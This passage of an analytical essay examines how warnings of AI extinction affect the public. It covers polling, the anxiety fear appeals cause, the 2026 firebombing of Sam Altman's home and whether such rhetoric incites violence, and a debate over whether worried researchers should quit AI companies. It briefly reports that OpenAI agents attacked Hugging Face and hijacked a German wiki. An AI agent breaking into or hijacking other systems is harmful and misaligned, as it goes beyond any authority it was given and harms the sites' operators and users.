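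After the resignation, the pollster David Shor, whom Zvi quotes, found that 64 per cent of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival". Earlier polls asked different questions, so this isn't clearly an increase. The wording is also easy to agree with, since someone who gives extinction a 2 per cent chance could reasonably say it is likely that AI *could* threaten survival.

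Shor's figures on salience are more informative because they compare the same measure over time. He said that salience had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year, though AI still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues, roughly level with crime. Most of what is known about public opinion after the resignation therefore suggests that people thought about AI more, but there is no good evidence that many changed their minds about whether it is dangerous.

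Coxon's posts can't account for all of that rise. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter that month asking the American government to support tools for pacing AI development. The weekend before Coxon resigned, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German wiki. Amodei published his essay on slowing down four days after the resignation.

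The Hugging Face attack had been public knowledge since July, so the sudden jump suggests that something in September triggered it. But the incidents probably helped make Coxon believable. At a later Senate hearing on rogue AI agents, a Republican senator displayed a slide about Hugging Face, and an observer Zvi quotes thought all the senators knew the details. An employee's prediction about 2030 would have given them much less to investigate. To separate the two influences, a pollster would have needed to question the same people before and after the posts and record who had seen them. Even then, people who follow AI news closely would have been more likely to see both the posts and the reports of the attacks.

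The episode still counts against the claim that talk of extinction makes people switch off. Trippenbach and colleagues found in 2025 that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the pause letter and the extinction statement, while searches for "AI regulation" rose only when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. A year later, an extinction warning set off a rush of political activity. By then people could connect the warning with real break-ins and with data centres near their homes, which fits the advice to make the danger concrete.

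### The cost in anxiety

Some critics say that these warnings harm people's mental health even if they also lead to useful laws. This worry is reasonable, because Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals raised fear by one standard deviation in the 71 samples where researchers measured it directly. That is over three times the appeals' average effect on attitudes and behaviour.

Feeling afraid after reading a message is different from having an anxiety disorder or losing sleep for months, and opinion polls can't measure that kind of harm. A person who tells Shor's pollsters that AI could threaten humanity's survival may then give it little thought, and AI's place at 22nd on the list suggests that this is common. To show that the warnings cause lasting distress, researchers would have to follow people over time and separate fear of extinction from the far more widespread fear of losing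 a job. In Shor's poll, 80 per cent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause widespread job losses within ten years.

The extended parallel process model gives reason to expect that people will be distressed if they think the threat is enormous and that they can do nothing about it. Telling them what they can do might help, if it would really be useful. Inventing an easy remedy to calm an audience would mislead them as much as exaggerating the danger.

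If some distress is unavoidable, how much it matters depends on what people gain from the warning. A doctor who tells her patient he has a tumour will frighten him, but he needs to know. She would have no such excuse for frightening him if she had misread the scan, or if she described the worst possible death when his risk was 2 per cent.

### Choosing a tone

The research supports changing the content of frightening warnings more than it supports removing the fear. A campaigner who thinks the danger is real should say what the audience can do and why it might work, and preferably ask for a single step, such as phoning a legislator before a vote. Raising fear beyond a moderate level probably adds nothing. Sceptical audiences need particular care, given how the gloomy climate message affected doubters. Individual reactions also vary. Zvi says Greg Casar, a member of Congress, became worried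 about extinction by reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, while MacAskill's donor was put off by what he took AI safety to mean.

None of this is evidence about whether AI is dangerous. The newcomers at Harvard may have raised their estimates because they heard a good argument for the first time, or because they didn't know enough to spot a bad one, and the survey results would be the same either way. Paul Ehrlich persuaded many readers of *The Population Bomb* that mass starvation was certain, and he was wrong. If Coxon's thread had sent all its readers into denial, a misaligned system would be just as likely to seek power, although fewer people would be trying to prevent it.

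## Violence, racing and other harms blamed on the warnings

A frightening message may drive one reader to violence even if it leaves most unmoved. At 3.37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and set fire to the top of a driveway gate. Nobody was hurt. In a *Criminal Complaint* sworn three days later, the FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) identified the man as Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Villalobos alleges that Moreno-Gama then went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair, and told security guards he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document about AI.

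The first of the document's three parts was titled "Your Last Warning". In it, he wrote that he had "killed /attempted to kill" Altman, listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors, and said that if he was going to advocate for others to kill, he must lead by example. The second part was about "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case Altman survived. The public knows the document mainly through the prosecutors' excerpts, but by the prosecutors' account, the motive had a lot to do with extinction.

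Critics quickly connected him with the protest group PauseAI. The group said he had no role in it, according to *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026). He had joined its Discord server about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. PauseAI said none explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous". Liron Shapira, a PauseAI member who hosts the podcast Doomed Debates, recalled him hinting that he might take matters into his own hands, and other members telling him that this was not what they did. Shapira said he was speaking from memory.

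Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* lists eight state charges, including two of attempted murder, and reports that a judge refused to release him before trial. The prosecutor said he had spent weeks planning the attack. His lawyer said he had no criminal record, had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and suffered from psychosis. According to Newsday (2026), she also said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI. Maxwell's (2026) *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* reports that police considered whether he had an accomplice because an unidentified woman had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout.

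On 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though his lawyers were not then pursuing that option. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). He also faced federal explosives and firearms charges.

If he was psychotic, warnings about AI may have shaped what he feared without causing his illness, and in another decade he might have fixed on something else. He might also never have attacked anyone without the warnings. A trial would have to decide what he did and intended, but it probably wouldn't settle which of these is true.

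### A second incident, and other grievances

Two days later, at about 3 a.m., police went to Altman's neighbourhood after a report of possible gunfire. San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) says that officers traced a car and detained two people. Police booked both for negligent discharge of a firearm, according to The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman’s home, days after Molotov attack* (2026). Despite its headline, the Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO’s home after last attack* (2026) acknowledges that the police announcement mentioned neither Altman nor a motive.

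Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, writes that the house was attacked twice in three days, but that it is unclear whether the pair behind the second attack, a shooting, were targeting Altman. Until someone establishes a motive, the shooting isn't evidence about whether warnings of extinction lead to violence.

Quiroz-Gutierrez also describes an attack in Indianapolis earlier that month, in which someone fired 13 shots at the home of a city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note saying "no data centers". Anger at the industry would exist even if nobody had mentioned extinction, because people oppose data centres for the water and electricity they use, and many artists and office workers fear for their income.

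### The argument that the warnings incite violence

The charge against the people who give the warnings runs roughly like this:

1. If AI is about to kill everyone, violence against the people building it is justified.
2. Campaigners and researchers tell the public that AI is about to kill everyone.
3. In a large enough audience, somebody will believe them and act on it.
4. They therefore share the blame for what that person does.

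The first step is wrong even for someone certain of catastrophe. The decision rule set out earlier multiplies the loss by the share of the risk that an action removes, and killing one executive removes almost none. OpenAI would appoint a new head, and its competitors would carry on. The attack could even increase the risk by discrediting people who want regulation. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow found that non-violent civil rights protests in the 1960s moved nearby white voters towards the Democrats, while protests where protesters turned violent moved them towards the Republicans. AI campaigners are in a different position, but they also need to win over people who don't yet support them.

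This reply is incomplete, because it seems to allow violence that would work. Most people also think that private citizens have no right to kill based on their own predictions, and the history of failed predictions gives them good reason to think so. Paul Ehrlich was sure of famines that did not happen, and killing someone to prevent them would have served no purpose.

The second step doesn't describe most of the warnings. The 2023 extinction statement gives no date or probability, and Altman signed it himself. In 2015 he had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. If publicly accepting the premise were enough to share the blame, Altman would be partly to blame for the attack on his own home, which is absurd. The step fits Yudkowsky and Soares better. The more certain and immediate a speaker makes death sound,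 the easier it is for an unstable listener to conclude that only desperate measures are left, so overconfidence here is risky as well as inaccurate.

The third step is plausible, but only as a claim about very rare events. Most American voters in the 2023 YouGov poll agreed with the extinction statement, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone. But if one in 50 million people would turn violent after hearing a warning, a warning that reaches 200 million people would be expected to produce four attackers.

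Whether the warnings are to blame depends on what counts as blame. A doctor who says that a tobacco company's products will kill a million people, and asks parliament to ban them, has predicted a harm and advocated a law, but she has not incited anyone to burn down the factory. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* in 1969, the American government can punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The document police found on Moreno-Gama, which urged killing and gave addresses, came much closer to incitement than anything the campaign groups are known to have published.

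People can bear some moral responsibility for legally protected speech if they could have foreseen the harm and easily avoided it. A speaker who honestly believes that AI could kill everyone has a strong reason to say so, but she can also say that violence is wrong and would fail, and avoid describing engineers as murderers. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute both condemned the attack, and the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, said that violence and intimidation have no place in the conversation about AI. Any organisation would say this after such an attack, so the condemnations are weak evidence of what these groups privately think, but they still matter to a follower who is looking for permission to use violence.

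Altman responded within hours. He published a photograph of his husband and child, hoping it would dissuade the next attacker, and wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified". He also asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". The request is reasonable, though his company benefits when its critics soften their language. The New Yorker had published a critical investigation of him a few days earlier, and some reports mentioned it alongside the attack. But if the prosecutor is right that the planning took weeks, the article can't have prompted it.

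### Airstrikes on data centres

Critics cite Yudkowsky's 2023 article in Time more often than any other text. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". According to Shapira, Marc Andreessen seized on the word "airstrikes" as proof that the movement had become violent. After the attack on Altman's home, Shapira invited anyone who considered the article a call for violence to debate him.

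Shapira's guest was Steven Balik, an activist short seller who calls Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist". Shapira argued that Yudkowsky was only describing how to enforce a treaty. He said that if a country breaks an agreement on which everyone's survival depends, the others can't let it continue, and force is the last resort. Balik answered that someone who mentions airstrikes can expect to be called such names, but he said that Yudkowsky was "full of hot air more than anything". Much of his complaint was about confusing, quasi-religious talk about AI, including from AI companies.

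Shapira is right that the article doesn't encourage private violence. States carry out airstrikes openly and under orders, and the proposal leaves decisions about force to governments. But his summary makes the article sound milder than it is. Yudkowsky also applied the threat to countries outside the agreement, and said that allied nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. A country that never signed a treaty hasn't broken it, and bombing its computers could start a war.

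That is a serious objection to the proposal as foreign policy. It would be just as serious if Moreno-Gama had never left Texas, and it is separate from the charge of incitement. Most laws and many treaties ultimately rest on force, and someone who admits this is not inviting readers to use force themselves.

### Does rhetoric cause violence?

Researchers have found that words can contribute to violence, though they have mostly studied hostile or aggressive language, not predictions of disaster. In *Fueling the Fire* (2014), the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe randomly varied whether political messages contained mildly violent metaphors, such as promises to "fight" for something. The metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities, but not overall. Kalmoe measured only survey answers, and very few people who endorse violence in a survey go on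 to commit any.

*Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), by the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, uses data on real crimes. When anti-refugee posts were frequent on a large German Facebook page, attacks on refugees rose more in towns where people used Facebook heavily, and internet and Facebook outages weakened this connection. This is fairly good evidence that the posts caused some of the attacks. But the posts stirred up hostility towards a group of people, whereas the extinction statement doesn't name any group or company.

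Neither study tests a sentence such as "AI could kill everyone". Together, they suggest that a speaker should worry more about presenting AI workers as enemies than about the size of the danger she describes, and that the effect is probably concentrated in a few people already inclined to violence. One attack by a man who may have been psychotic can't show much more than that.

### Did the warnings start the race?

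*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a 2025 essay, argues that people who warned about superintelligence spread the belief that it was achievable and supremely powerful, and so inspired the founding of the companies they now say will destroy us. Altman made a similar claim in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind to raise money and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

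Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but the history largely supports him:

- **DeepMind** (2010). Shane Legg, one of its three founders, had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and considered AI a leading threat to humanity. The founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute.
- **OpenAI** (2015). Elon Musk, who helped to found it, had endorsed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the year before. In an email to Musk, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.
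- **Anthropic** (2021). Its founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led the first large investment in the company. Two years later his institute published the letter asking such companies to pause.

These facts show that the warnings influenced who founded the companies, but not how much sooner powerful AI arrived as a result, which depends on what would have happened without the warnings. The modern boom began in 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, using graphics chips that Nvidia had developed mainly for video games. Google, Facebook and Baidu were soon competing to hire experts. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Hardly any of this depended on a fear of extinction, and somebody would have built large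 language models anyway.

OpenAI did speed up AI development, however. It bet on making language models much larger when few others would, and it released ChatGPT in November 2022 while Google was withholding its own chatbot. Competitors then hurried to catch up. The warnings therefore probably made today's systems arrive sooner, perhaps by a few years, though nobody can confidently say by how much.

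A few years could matter a lot if researchers needed them to learn how to align AI. But the same warnings led to most alignment research, including some inside these companies. Without the warnings, Google might have reached the same systems a little later, with far fewer people working on how to control them. Whether that would have been safer depends on how useful the research turns out to be, which is still in dispute.

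The essay also conflates two beliefs. A reader convinced by Bostrom that superintelligence could be fatal does not yet have a reason to build it. To found a company, he must also believe that nobody can stop it from being built and that he would be more careful than anyone else who might build it. Each group of founders believed something like this, and each added a competitor to the race. The damage came largely from this second belief, which a warning can omit or argue against.

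The criticism that warnings advertise AI is weaker for warnings given now. In 2010 very few investors had heard of superintelligence, so a warning could introduce them to it. By 2026 AI companies were advertising their own power, and investors could hardly have learned anything new from another warning. The criticism may still apply to warnings that reach governments, because a minister who learns that superintelligence would be decisive may want it before a rival country gets it. It would help if people who give that warning added that a country can't benefit from superintelligence without being able to control it.

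### Should worried people stop building?

In autumn 2026, people who accept the risk were arguing over a newer version of the founders' choice. In his post "Against SURA", Scott Alexander criticised a strategy he named "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". By his definition, its supporters think AI companies that take alignment seriously must stop regardless of what their competitors do. They also think employees who take it seriously should quit, even if they work on safety, and a country that takes it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if others keep racing.

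Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with Alexander but tried to state his case in terms Alexander would accept. By this account, Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. He thinks that if humanity survives, it may well be through Plan C, his name for everything else. Plan C works best if the people building AI understand alignment and have some lead over less careful competitors, and SURA would remove those people.

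A calculation with invented figures shows when SURA would make sense. In it, a global pause gives humanity a 95 per cent chance of survival, and a SURA campaign doubles the chance of a pause but makes survival less likely if the campaign fails.

| | Chance of a pause | Survival without a pause | Overall chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist, no campaign | 10% | 70% | 72.5% |
| Optimist, with campaign | 20% | 65% | 71% |
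| Pessimist, no campaign | 10% | 30% | 36.5% |
| Pessimist, with campaign | 20% | 25% | 39% |

The same campaign lowers the chance of survival by the optimist's estimates and raises it by the pessimist's. The optimist should support it only if it lowers the chance of surviving without a pause by less than about 3 percentage points, while the pessimist can accept a drop of up to about 8. Much of the disagreement over SURA is therefore about Carlsmith's third premise, which concerns how hard alignment is.

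Alexander is one of the optimists. In an exchange that Zvi quotes, he said that a really good version of Plan C would have at least a 90 per cent chance of working. He puts the overall chance of doom at 25 per cent, and said a really good plan should cut that by a little more than half. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. He would rather risk war with a country whose laboratory was working towards superintelligence, a position close to that of Yudkowsky's Time article.

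Zvi is less sure than either of them. He agrees with Alexander that if Plan C succeeds, it will be because existing alignment methods last just long enough for AI to take over the research, and he thinks this might be possible. But he worries that the methods may not be good enough and that the companies may apply them carelessly. He thinks even a perfectly aligned AI could lead to disaster, because nobody has a good plan for what to do with it. He also rejects what he takes to be Alexander's view that models pick up virtue by learning to imitate people.

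Zvi's main reply is that Alexander judges SURA as if everyone would follow it. Zvi agrees that Plan C would suffer if every worried researcher resigned. But the full version of SURA has few supporters, and the effect is less obvious when only some researchers resign. Those who leave may draw attention to the danger, as Jacob Coxon did, and Zvi expects that reasonable forms of SURA would help even Plan C. This seems plausible for the first few resignations. Later ones will probably attract less notice, while each still removes a worried researcher from a company, so the harm to Plan C could outweigh the benefit as more people leave.

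Zvi thinks that helping to build something that might kill everyone is wrong without a very good reason. The usual reason is that somebody less careful would do it instead. Zvi rejects that as an excuse for nearly anything, although he accepts that a person might weigh the harms and benefits and go ahead. When Alexander compared working at an AI company with paying to use its models, Zvi was appalled, because one customer's subscription makes almost no difference to whether anyone builds a superintelligence.

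Alexander and Zvi both still want a global pause, and Zvi says their practical differences are smaller than they first appear. The differences would still matter to a safety researcher at Anthropic who is thinking of resigning, because Alexander's argument is a reason to stay and Zvi starts from the view that she should probably leave.
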